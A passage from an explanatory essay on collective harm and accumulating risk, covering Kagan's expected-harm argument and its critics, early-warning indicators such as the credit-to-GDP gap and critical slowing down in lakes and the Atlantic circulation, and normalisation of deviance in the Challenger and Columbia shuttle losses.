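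Parfit held that an effect can be a harm even if nobody perceives it. That is plausible for a toxin that slightly damages a million livers. Kagan finds it hard to believe about pain, because what is bad about pain is how it feels, and a pain that feels no worse does not seem to be worse.

In Warren Quinn's self-torturer case (1990), one person makes all the contributions. He wears a device that can only be turned up. Each increase is too small to feel and earns him a large sum. He prefers each setting to the one before, but at the end he would give back all the money to return to where he started. Because he affects only himself, the trouble can't come only from people ignoring the harm they do to others.

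### The expected-harm argument

Kagan's view is that each contribution in such cases is wrong for an ordinary reason, which is that it risks too much. His argument has five premises:

1. If everyone contributes, the total loss is larger than the total benefit to the contributors.
2. At some point a single contribution makes the outcome worse. There may be one such point with a large loss, or many with small ones.
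3. A contributor does not know whether the total will land on such a point.
4. Without special information, he should put the chance at about one in N, where N is the number of contributions among which the point lies.
5. People should judge an act by its expected results.

If the loss is L and each contribution benefits the contributor by b, a contribution is worth b − L/N on average. By the first premise, L is larger than the total benefit, Nb, so this value is negative. The chance of doing harm shrinks as N grows, but the expected harm stays the same if the possible loss grows in proportion to N.

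Kagan's main example is a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher ignores single sales but orders a crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. The shopper has one chance in 25 of causing an order for 25 more chickens, so on average the purchase causes one chicken to be raised and killed, as it would if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

It does not matter whether he is the 25th in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens that day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two for 66 buyers as well. None of the 67 made a difference, including the 50th, whose purchase prompted the second order. If exactly 50 people buy, each of them made a difference, including the first. The same is true of a build-up of equal contributions, where removing any one of them would keep the total below the threshold as surely as removing the last. (A sandpile is different, because there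 the effect of a grain depends on where it lands.)

Suppose that one of the next million contributions will cross a threshold, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that crossing it would cost $10 billion. Each contribution then carries an expected loss of $10,000. If it earns its maker $50, the expected loss is 200 times the gain. If the threshold lay somewhere among the next billion contributions instead, the expected loss would be $10, which is less than the gain. We therefore can't judge a contribution by its tiny chance of causing harm without multiplying that chance by the size of the loss.

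If there is certain to be a threshold within the million contributions, the figure rises as contributions pass safely. After 900,000, the threshold must lie among the last 100,000, so the figure for each of those is $100,000. A long safe record is then a reason for more concern about the next contribution. The figure can rise much less if there may be no threshold in the range, because the safe record is also evidence that there is none. If the chance of a threshold is initially one in ten, the figure starts at $1,000 and is only about $1,100 after 900,000 safe contributions.

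### When people know the margin

Kagan allows one exception. He imagines that well-informed friends of the chicken industry phone the shopper and prove that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The shopper then knows that his purchase will have no bad effect, so its expected harm is zero.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) that we often know enough to be in nearly that position. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer has about one chance in 5,000 of causing 5,000 extra shirts, which comes to one shirt on average. But anyone who knows Richard's sales knows that they will almost certainly not exceed 18,000.

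A rough calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000, with about 95 per cent of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that sales come to exactly 18,001 is about one in 80 billion, so a purchase causes 0.00000006 of a shirt on average instead of one. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar slack at every stage, such as unsold meat that goes into dog food. Even a small amount of slack can make the average effect of a purchase tiny, as long as the slack is reliable.

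Hedden (2020), in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack moves thresholds further apart rather than removing them, and that a threshold that is harder to reach usually has a larger effect when reached. To conclude that a purchase is harmless, a shopper would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how much everyone else will buy. Budolfson supplies both facts for Richard's shirts, but Hedden argues that even industry experts don't know them for chickens, especially over the many years in which lower profits might lead farmers to invest in something else. A purchase can also be wrong if its expected effect is less than one chicken. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of 100 meals, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough.

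Hedden's argument is the stronger one for markets that nobody oversees. He concedes, though, that a user's ignorance of both the limit and the load is not quite enough to support it, because the two might be linked. If whoever runs a system deliberately keeps its limit well above the expected load, a user can be confident of a wide margin without knowing either figure. Hedden sees no such link in factory farming, but it is normal in engineering, where designers allow for far more than the usual load, as they did on the Kosi.

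Budolfson's example also leaves out the carry-over that makes a build-up dangerous. For simplicity, he stipulates that Richard's shirts fall apart within a month, so none remain the next month. A shirt sold in March therefore doesn't reduce April's margin, whereas silt that settles in March is still there in April. When the margin is wide, today's contribution will not cause the failure today, but it uses up some of the margin. It stays harmless only if something removes it or the build-up stops before the margin runs out.

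### Build-ups with no deciding contribution

Kagan's second premise, that some single contribution makes things worse, is obvious for a crate of chickens but not for pain. To prove it for pain, he imagines asking the victim of the torture machine whether he is in pain. The victim answers "no" with all the switches off and "yes" with all of them on, so his answer must change somewhere in between. The change may be slight, such as reporting mild discomfort 11 times in a hundred instead of 10. But Kagan argues that if the answers differ, the feelings do too, so at least one switch makes a difference.

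Nefsky replied to Kagan in a 2011 paper on what she calls the problem of collective harm. Barnett divides Nefsky's objection into two parts. First, a change in what the victim reports need not reflect a change in what he feels. Hedden suggests that damage to the victim's tissues might affect his answers directly. Second, if Kagan argues from the feelings alone, his proof has the same form as an ancient puzzle. A man with a full head of hair is not bald and a man with none is, yet no single hair seems to make the difference. Few people would accept the first two facts as proof that one particular hair does. Similarly, there may be no exact number of fish at which a population loses the ability to replace itself.

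Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion is false. Barnett and Hedden each try to establish Kagan's conclusion with a different argument.

Barnett imagines a staircase with 10,000 steps and a canteen on each. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the one on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint. A thirsty traveller stands on every step. Before they drink, the traveller at the bottom proposes that she go to the top while everyone else moves down one step. She would gain nearly a pint, and the others would lose one drop each. If a drop never affects anyone's suffering, the move helps her and hurts nobody, so total suffering falls. But afterwards every step still has one traveller and the same canteen. If the travellers are all alike, the total cannot have changed. Repeating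 the move 10,000 times would return everyone to their original step, after 10,000 supposed improvements. Barnett concludes that a drop can make a difference.

This argument uses no reports or chain of barely different feelings, but it does assume that helping one person without changing anyone else's suffering reduces the total. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson point out in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions* that someone who thinks each drop is harmless could reject a principle of this kind, but they say that another convincing argument refutes that view without it.

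Hedden's argument depends on the difference between pains that are exactly equal and pains that are impossible to tell apart. If A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. A thousand steps that each leave the pain exactly the same therefore can't lead from no pain to agony, but a thousand increases too small for a person to notice can, just as a thousand changes too small for a thermometer to register can bring water to the boil. So some switch does increase the pain, even if neither the victim nor anyone else could say which.

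Hedden then finds a gap in his own argument. Two outcomes may be neither better nor worse than each other without being exactly equal. For example, someone may judge a career in philosophy neither better nor worse than one in journalism, and an extra $100 a year in either career would not change that judgment. If each contribution to a build-up brings a mixture of gains and losses that nobody can weigh precisely, every step could be "not worse" than the one before, even though the last is far worse than the first. Hedden thinks climate change may be like this.

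Even then, something like the L/N calculation can still work. Suppose four people have a switch each, and one of them thinks it equally likely that none, one, two or all three of the others will flip theirs. If she flips hers, the total will be one, two, three or four, with a quarter chance of each. If she doesn't, it will be none, one, two or three. Totals of one, two and three are equally likely either way, so they cancel out however hard they are to compare. Flipping her switch therefore replaces a quarter chance of the best outcome, where nobody flips, with a quarter chance of the worst, where all four do. With N people the chance is 1/N, and the argument doesn't depend on there being a deciding contribution.

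The cancelling argument depends on the contributor being completely unsure what the others will do, and Hedden admits that his result may fail when she is not. A driver deciding whether to use a car, for example, does not think it equally likely that nobody else will drive and that everybody will. The argument is therefore weakest for very large groups with settled habits, where most people feel that their own contribution makes no difference.

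The objection from vagueness matters less for a physical build-up. A metal part either breaks in a given cycle or does not, and the lake model has an exact tipping point, even if nobody knows where it is for a real lake. Vagueness is a more serious problem when the harm itself comes in degrees, as with pain, unfairness or loss of trust.

### If others will cross the threshold anyway

The L/N calculation assumes that the loss would not have happened if one person had abstained. But in many build-ups, another contribution would soon have replaced the missing one. Kagan makes this point about the butcher's shop, where the next customer would have triggered the order if the 50th had walked past. In that case, one contribution only makes the failure happen sooner. If 1,000 equal contributions arrive every day and none leaves the stock, each brings the failure forward by a thousandth of a day,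 or about 86 seconds.

Suppose the failure will kill 500 people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years. If it happens 86 seconds sooner, they lose a total of 12 hours of life. This harm is the same for the first contribution as for the last, and calculating it does not require knowing where the threshold is. A drain can make the harm larger, because if a dredger removes 900 contributions' worth every day, the stock grows by only 100 a day, and one more contribution brings the failure forward by about 14 minutes.

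Twelve hours shared among 500 people is a small harm, but these harms add up to far less than the victims lose. Suppose the threshold is a million contributions away, which is 1,000 days. A million contributions at 12 hours each come to 1,000 days of life for each victim, or less than three years, yet each victim actually loses 40 years. Nobody counts the other 37 years, because everyone who does the calculation assumes that other people will carry on contributing.

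The 86-second measure correctly describes what one contributor can change alone, but it leaves out what contributors could change together and any influence one person's example has on the rest. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), defends the measure for cases where everyone else is determined to cause the harm whatever I do. In such cases, he argues, my abstaining achieves nothing and the fault is theirs. He adds that a moral theory is in trouble only if people who successfully follow it cause the harm together. A thousand contributors a day would cause the harm together in this way if each reasoned that their own contribution makes a difference of only 86 seconds.

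The size of the harm also depends on the comparison. A contribution takes away 86 seconds compared with what would have happened if one person had abstained, but it is part of what took 40 years from the victims compared with a world in which nobody contributed. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross defends a view on which claims about harm depend on the context in which someone makes them, which would allow both descriptions to be true in different conversations. That may settle how to talk about a contribution, but a person deciding whether to make one still needs to know which comparison to use.

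*Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, proposes another measure, which is how secure a harm is, or roughly how hard it is to avert. It argues that people have a reason not to make a harm more secure, even when their act does not decide whether it happens. In the village with a limit of 60, when 75 anglers take an extra fish, 16 of them would have had to abstain to prevent the crash. If one more joins in, 17 would have had to abstain. This gives the 76th angler a reason to abstain, though the proposal needs a way to weigh that reason against the value of a fish.

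The 86-second figure also assumes that the threshold will certainly be crossed, which people can seldom know. A build-up may end because of a ban, a cheaper alternative or a change of habit. Suppose the threshold is exactly 4 million contributions away, and the build-up is equally likely to end at any total up to 10 million. There is then one chance in 10 million that the others will stop exactly one contribution short, in which case an extra contribution causes the failure. If it does, 500 people lose 40 years each, or 20,000 years in total, so the expected harm is about 17.5 hours of life. There is also a 60 per cent chance that the others will cross the threshold anyway. The extra contribution then brings the failure forward, with a loss of 12 hours of life, which adds about 7 hours to the expected harm. Most of the expected harm in this example therefore comes from the possibility that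 other people will stop in time.

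## Detecting the approach of a threshold

People can stop a build-up in time only if they know that the margin is running out. They can measure the stock and compare it with the level at which similar systems have failed, as geologists do with a river's ridge. They can also watch how the system responds to small disturbances, because some systems recover more slowly as they near a tipping point. Unlike measuring the stock, this doesn't require knowing what is accumulating or roughly how much is too much, but it works only for some thresholds. Tests of AI models' capabilities are closer to measuring a stock, because they measure a level.

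### Measuring the stock: debt before a banking crisis

Households and companies often borrow heavily for years before a banking crisis. Each loan may be sensible for both lender and borrower, and a bank could write off any one without trouble. The stock is the outstanding debt, which repayments reduce. If debt grows much faster than incomes for long enough, an ordinary fall in house prices can leave many borrowers at once unable to pay.

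*Assessing the risk of banking crises* (Borio and Lowe, 2002), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), proposed indicators that might reveal such a build-up. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of private debt to a country's annual output, minus the long-term trend of that ratio. If debt is 160 per cent of output and the trend is 150 per cent, the gap is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the trend allows for the harmless growth in debt that comes as a financial system develops. Economists calculate the trend for each date from earlier data only, so that tests on past crises use roughly the information a regulator had at the time.

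Drehmann (2013), in *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, ran such a test on 39 economies with 33 crises, using data that began in 1970 at the earliest. An alarm sounded whenever the gap exceeded a chosen value, and it counted as correct if a crisis began within three years. Drehmann gives the false-alarm rate as a fraction of the share of crises caught, and multiplying the two gives the last column here:

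| Gap that sets off the alarm | Crises caught | Quiet periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 91% | 44% |
| 4 points | 85% | 35% |
| 6 points | 82% | 27% |
| 8 points | 79% | 21% |
| 10 points | 70% | 15% |

A regulator who raises an alarm's threshold to get fewer false alarms will also miss more crises. Britain had crises in 1991 and 2007. According to the BIS article *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), an alarm set at 9 points catches both, but one set above 11.5 misses the second.

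The results also depend on measuring the whole stock of credit. When Drehmann counted only loans from domestic banks, an alarm set at 10 points detected 48 per cent of crises instead of 70 per cent. Bank lending in Britain did not build up much before 2007, because much of the money came from investors who bought packaged loans. In the United States at the time of the study, banks supplied as little as 30 per cent of private credit.

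Some of the false alarms were useful. The gap often widens five to seven years before a crisis, so a three-year rule counts the warning as false even though the danger was real. In Germany it gave a warning around 2000 and no crisis followed, but the country's banks came under enough strain that extra capital would have helped them. The gap missed the German crisis of 2007 because the losses came mainly from American and Irish investments, which could not have shown up in a measure of German debt.

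Since 2010, the international bank rules called Basel III have used the gap as a guide to the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in a boom and can use to absorb losses in a bust. Under the guide, the buffer starts when the gap reaches 2 percentage points and rises linearly to a maximum of 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets at 10 points, so a gap of 6 points corresponds to a buffer of 1.25 per cent. Regulators may depart from these figures. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, defend this use of the gap. They compared six indicators across 26 countries and found that the gap was the best single indicator from two to five years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt did better.

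The 10-point mark would have worked reasonably well on a few dozen past crises, but unlike the critical length of a crack, it was not derived from a mechanism that causes failure at that level. The crises were also less independent than their number suggests. Of the 19 crises for which the 2018 BIS article could compare all its indicators, 12 belonged to the financial crisis that began in 2007. The trend is also open to dispute. Kauko and Tolo (2020) used longer records and found that the best trend follows the debt ratio much more closely than the usual one does. With either trend, a long enough boom pulls the trend upwards, so the gap can close while the debt is still there.

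### Measuring the response: critical slowing down

A system that is safely away from a tipping point soon recovers from a small disturbance. If a storm washes a little extra phosphorus into a healthy lake, the drain removes it. Let x be the distance of the system from its usual state. For small disturbances,

dx/dt = −λx,

where λ is the recovery rate. After a time t, a fraction e^(−λt) of the disturbance remains.

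The recovery rate, λ, is the rate at which the drain removes any excess minus the rate at which feedback, such as the release of phosphorus from the mud, adds to it. As the lake nears its tipping point, the feedback grows until it cancels the drain and λ falls to zero. This loss of recovery speed is called critical slowing down. In the shallow-lake model with b = 0.52, λ is 0.52 with no input, about 0.28 at an input of 0.05, about 0.10 at 0.07, and zero at the tipping value of 0.074.

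Nobody needs to disturb the system deliberately to see it, because weather and other chance events do so all the time. Suppose that these shocks are random and independent, and that over a short time dt they add σ²dt to the variance of x, which is the average of its squared distance from the usual state. Over the same time, recovery multiplies x by 1 − λdt and therefore multiplies its variance, V, by about 1 − 2λdt. The variance settles where the loss equals the gain, at 2λV = σ², so

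V = σ²/(2λ).

A second statistic is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next. After an interval Δt, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of the earlier deviation is still present, and the shocks that have arrived since are unrelated to it. The autocorrelation is therefore e^(−λΔt). If someone takes a measurement once a day and λ is a rate per day, slowing down has these effects:

| λ | Days for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation from one day to the next | Variance, compared with λ = 1 |
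|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 10 |

It helps to watch both the variance and the autocorrelation. Stormier weather could raise the variance tenfold without changing λ, but it would leave the autocorrelation at 0.37. The autocorrelation can also rise without a change in λ if the shocks start to last longer, for example if weeks of rain replace single storms.

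Observers also have to estimate these figures from limited data. With 28 daily measurements and a true autocorrelation of 0.37, the typical random error is about 0.18. A rise to 0.90 would stand out, but a rise to 0.61, which means the recovery rate has halved, might not. A lake's algae respond within days, so a month of data can be enough to see a large change, whereas a system that takes decades to recover would need centuries of records.

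### Peter Lake

Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in northern Michigan, were two basins of one hourglass-shaped lake until people built an earth dike between them. The lakes are similar and share weather, so ecologists can change Peter and use Paul for comparison.

In 2008 Peter Lake held mostly small fish, which eat the tiny animals that graze on algae. It had only about 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, set out to tip the lake slowly into a state dominated by bass, like Paul Lake's. They added 12 bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more that July. The bass produced nearly 1,300 young in 2009. By about 18 August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of algae.

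The team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every day during three summers, and calculated the warning statistics over the preceding 28 days. They tried windows from 14 to 42 days, and those shorter than about 20 gave noisy results. For most of July 2009, the recovery rate in Peter Lake was close to zero and the autocorrelation was close to one. Its variance was well above Paul Lake's for much of the year. These signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

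It is less clear whether the warnings came before the tipping point. Carpenter and colleagues write that they could be detected during the transition, and by July 2009 the food web was already reorganising. A manager who saw the warnings at that stage might have been too late to reverse the change. Nobody tried to, so the experiment did not test this.

*Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) describes a second experiment, in which researchers added fertiliser to Peter Lake every day from 1 June 2015. The daily dose was 3 mg of phosphorus per square metre, or about 81 g for the whole 2.7-hectare lake. Before starting, the researchers had set the statistical boundaries at which they would stop. They reached those boundaries on 29 June, after adding about 2.3 kg of phosphorus.

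Pace, Batt and colleagues (2017) report in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* that algal pigments in Peter Lake then fell quickly and became similar to those in Paul Lake, which had received no fertiliser. A third lake, where fertiliser additions continued, had a large bloom. Pace said in a University of Virginia press release (2017) that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

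This is the best evidence that such a warning can lead to a successful rescue. The researchers committed to a rule in advance, and the third lake shows roughly what would have happened if they had kept adding fertiliser. But they had been fertilising Peter Lake for only four weeks and could stop in a day. A lake with decades of phosphorus in its mud might have stayed green after the fertiliser stopped, and the farmers around a lake in farm country could not all have stopped at once. Pace and colleagues consider it safer to keep excess nutrients out than to wait for a warning.

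The amount of notice also varies. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, report on six whole-lake fertilisations, counting each lake in each year separately. Five led to blooms, and at least one indicator gave a warning in all but one instance, between 1 and 61 days ahead. Two months is enough time to cut off a source of nutrients or warn swimmers, but little can be done in a day.

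### Looking only at systems that collapsed

Experiments on whole lakes are rare, so much of the evidence for critical slowing down comes from old records. Researchers find a collapse and check whether variance and autocorrelation were rising before it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, showed that this procedure can produce false warnings. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed because of an unlucky run of shocks. When they looked only at the simulations that had collapsed, variance and autocorrelation gave false warnings unusually often.

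A run of bad luck resembles slowing down. If several shocks push a population in the same direction, each measurement is close to the last and far from the usual level, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. The same pattern must occur in many populations that later recover, but researchers don't select those for study. Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid this selection bias. The Peter Lake researchers also avoided much of it, because they chose the lake before anything had happened to it.

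In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) tested the method on ordinary long-term plankton records from several lakes around the world. They first checked whether the abrupt changes in these records were tipping points, and found that few were. Most warning indicators predicted the changes no better than chance, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers had prepared the data. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, while a recent machine-learning method did poorly.

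These findings are compatible with those from Peter Lake, where researchers pushed the lake slowly in a known direction, took measurements every day and had an untouched lake next door for comparison. Carpenter and colleagues say they designed the experiment to give the signals the best chance of appearing. The experiment shows that slowing down can be detected in a whole ecosystem, but O'Brien and colleagues' study suggests that a typical monitoring programme would seldom benefit from looking for it.

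### When will the Atlantic circulation tip?

The best-known dispute over these methods is about an ocean current. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface water lighter, so it sinks less readily. The weaker circulation then brings less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. This feedback could create a tipping point. Researchers first used autocorrelation as an early warning in a model of the ocean circulation, according to Batt and colleagues, and it rose towards one as the model approached the tipping point.

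Continuous measurements of the Atlantic circulation began only in 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore instead used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870, adjusted for global warming. They found rising variance and autocorrelation. Unlike the lake researchers, they also estimated when λ would reach zero. Their central estimate was 2057, with a 95 per cent range from 2025 to 2095, if emissions continued on their current path.

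An invented example shows why the date of a collapse is much harder to estimate than the direction of the trend. Near a tipping point like the one in the lake model, the square of λ falls in a straight line if the pressure on the system rises steadily. Suppose that λ was 1 in 1950 and 0.8 in 2020. Its square fell from 1 to 0.64 in 70 years, and at that pace it would reach zero after another 124 years, in 2144. But if the true value in 2020 was 0.7, the date is 2087, and if it was 0.9, the date is 2318. An error of 0.1 in λ, which is difficult to estimate, therefore moves the predicted date by decades or centuries. The calculation also assumes that the decline follows a straight line and that a tipping point exists.

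Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) examined how much such choices matter in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. The same general approach gave tipping dates from 2050 to 8065, depending on the temperature dataset and how the circulation was represented. They also pointed out that ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century. Later researchers filled the gaps by calculation, and a change in the number of gaps can alter variance and autocorrelation even if the ocean's behavior stays the same.

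The criticism of the date is convincing, but it does not show that the circulation is safe, and Ben-Yami and colleagues do not claim that it does. More recent work uses simulations of the ocean's physics, and its results also differ on the danger. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, examined 34 climate models and found that the circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) looked at simulations that continue beyond 2100. In their high-emission runs, the northern part of the circulation shut down some decades after winter mixing in the far North Atlantic had collapsed. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a collapse, since a weak circulation can survive after its northern part has shut down.

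If the mechanism in these simulations is right, the depth of winter mixing may be more useful to watch than the autocorrelation of surface temperatures. It directly measures a process that keeps the circulation going, and oceanographers can check it without assuming that λ will follow a particular curve.

### Thresholds that give no signal

A system recovers more slowly from disturbances when the forces that restore it weaken, so slow recovery can't be used to predict a failure in which those forces don't weaken. A metal part springs back after each load almost as fast when its crack is nearly critical as when the crack was new, so an inspector has to find the crack and measure it. A river returns to its channel after each small flood until one flood shifts its course, and the height of its bed is a better guide to that risk than the speed of its return. When the limit is fixed, as in these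 cases, detecting its approach requires measuring how much has accumulated.

Cascades are difficult to anticipate with either method. As in the sandpile, the total load is a poor predictor of when one will occur, and a system that spends much of its time near a critical state has no steady approach to detect.

The signal can fail even at a tipping point. A single large shock can turn a lake from clear to turbid while it still recovers quickly from small disturbances. Pressure can also rise too fast to show up in the statistics. If a lake tips within two weeks, a 28-day window will consist mainly of measurements from before the change began. Carpenter and colleagues write that the method may fail when change is fast, when measurement errors are large, or when interacting processes dampen the signal.

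The opposite mistake is also possible, because a system can slow down without having a tipping point. In the shallow-lake model, a lake with b = 0.66 is fully reversible, yet its recovery rate falls from 0.66 to about 0.01 as the input rises, and then increases again. For most of that time, its statistics would look much like those of a lake about to turn green permanently. An observer can infer from the signal that recovery is weakening, but needs some understanding of the mechanism to know whether the change would be permanent.

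### How often a good alarm is wrong

The forecast of large slides in the steel beads would give mostly false warnings, and so will even a much more accurate alarm if few systems are near a threshold. Suppose that 5 per cent of systems are near a threshold, and that an alarm detects 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are near a threshold, and the alarm detects 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30 per cent, are correct.

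The alarm still raises the chance that a given system is near a threshold from 5 per cent to 30, and if it stays silent the chance falls to about 1 per cent. But the same alarm would be right 89 per cent of the time if half the systems were near a threshold, and less than 8 per cent of the time if only one in a hundred were. This is a reason for caution about results from experimental lakes. In the six trials that Wilkinson and colleagues report, five lakes bloomed because the researchers had fertilised them to produce blooms, so almost any alarm would have been right.

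*Early warning indicators of banking crises* describes an indicator based on household debt payments whose false-alarm rate is about a fifth of its hit rate, and wrongly explains this as one false call for every five correct ones. That would be true only if the years before crises were as common as quiet years. If one calendar quarter in ten falls within the three years before a crisis, the indicator gives about 1.8 false calls for every correct one. On the same assumption, a credit gap above 10 points would be a correct warning in at most a third of the quarters in which it occurs, and a gap above 2 points in at most a fifth.

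A second alarm can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With two alarms as good as the one in the example, both would sound for 32 of the 50 systems near a threshold and for about 10 of the other 950, so 77 per cent of the double alarms would be true. Combining variance and autocorrelation from the same record helps much less, because both depend on λ and one unusual summer can distort them together. Measurements of the stock and of the response are more likely to go wrong for different reasons. The BIS economists found a similar benefit from combining debt with property prices.

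How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how people respond to them. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite estimates that each extra percentage point of required bank capital lowers output by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, so the full buffer of 2.5 points would cost about 0.25 to 0.5 per cent of output. Borio and Lowe put the typical loss of output in a banking crisis at 10 per cent or more. If the buffer prevented a quarter of a 10 per cent loss, it would be worth its cost if at least 10 to 20 per cent of the alarms were true. A regulator could therefore reasonably act on a credit gap of 10 points even though most of these warnings would be false.

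## Why organisations see the signs and carry on

On the Kosi, local engineers had asked for protection works at the place that later broke, and their department turned them down. Since the 1970s, accident researchers have tried to explain why organisations so often have evidence of a coming failure and carry on as before. Three of them describe a build-up within the organisation itself, as well as any physical build-up in the metal or the riverbed.

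### Three accounts of what builds up

The British sociologist Barry Turner read 84 official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Most of the disasters had what he called an incubation period, often years long, in which events that contradicted the organisation's beliefs about its hazards piled up while people overlooked or misread them. At Aberfan in Wales, a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. The tip had slipped before, and the local council had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. Turner found that such warnings fail for ordinary reasons. The facts are scattered among people who don't talk to each other, staff are busy with a different hazard, or managers assume that outsiders who complain don't understand the work. The stock in his account is the set of uncorrected mistaken beliefs. An inspection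 that corrects one is a drain, and the trigger is the event that makes the mistake impossible to ignore.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen put more weight on pressure than on error as a cause of accidents. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes people at work as free to move within three boundaries, set by business failure, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers push away from the first and staff push away from the second, so daily practice drifts towards the third. Safeguards overlap, so when one lapses the others still hold and nothing visible happens. This movement builds up until an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can trigger an accident, even though everyone involved may be right about their own part of the work.

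Neither account fully explains how experts can notice a fault, study it carefully and still go ahead. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term normalisation of deviance for a process in which an organisation finds a departure from what its designers expected, examines it, formally accepts it, and then comes to regard it as normal. Here the stock is the range of accepted departures and the written reasons for accepting them.

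### Challenger

The space shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters to take off, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, sealed every joint between segments, with the second as a backup to the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. Tests in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly at ignition instead of tightening, and some NASA engineers objected to the design, but managers judged it safe to fly.

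After each flight, crews recovered the boosters from the sea and took them apart. These are the inspections that mattered most:

| Flight | What inspectors found | Why the next flight could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a first ring | Engineers blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring, and changed how crews applied it |
| February 1984 | About 1 mm of erosion in each of two joints | Engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 2.3 mm, and a ring with 2.4 mm missing had sealed in a test |
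| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot had passed the first ring in two joints | The erosion was within earlier experience, and the second ring was there as a backup |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had burned through to 4.3 mm, and the second was damaged | Engineers concluded that a weak leak test had missed a badly seated ring, and strengthened the test |

Each decision became a reason for the next. Engineers compared the 1984 damage with the damage from 1981, then judged later flights against a maximum calculated in 1984. When soot got past the first ring, they relied on the second, although NASA had decided in 1982 that it could not count on the second ring as a backup. The erosion in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. NASA responded with a formal constraint on further launches, but its booster manager waived the constraint before every later flight.

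On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's last launch, the forecast implied that the rings would be at about −2°C at launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 12°C. They took that figure from the January 1985 flight, so even they were treating a flight with damaged seals as the edge of the safe range. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion. One of their written reasons was that the rings could withstand three times the erosion of January 1985. The next morning a joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew.

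The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission, rejected the idea that this factor of three was a safety margin. The design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that engineers did not understand the joint. "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred," he wrote. The safe returns were also weak evidence. Before the accident, seven flights had come back with damage in joints of the kind that failed. Seven flights without a loss are too few to rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a chance of loss as high as 35 per cent on each such flight.

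The amount of O-ring damage that NASA and Thiokol would accept grew from flight to flight, and this kept the shuttle flying until an unusually cold day. The damage itself did not accumulate, because every flight had new rings. The joint's failure on Challenger can therefore fairly be described as a repeated gamble that went wrong in the cold.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven crew died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that the original requirements forbade the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, yet foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. As shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to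 treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster. Managers ordered a study but launched two more shuttles, including Columbia, before it was due.

### The objection from hindsight

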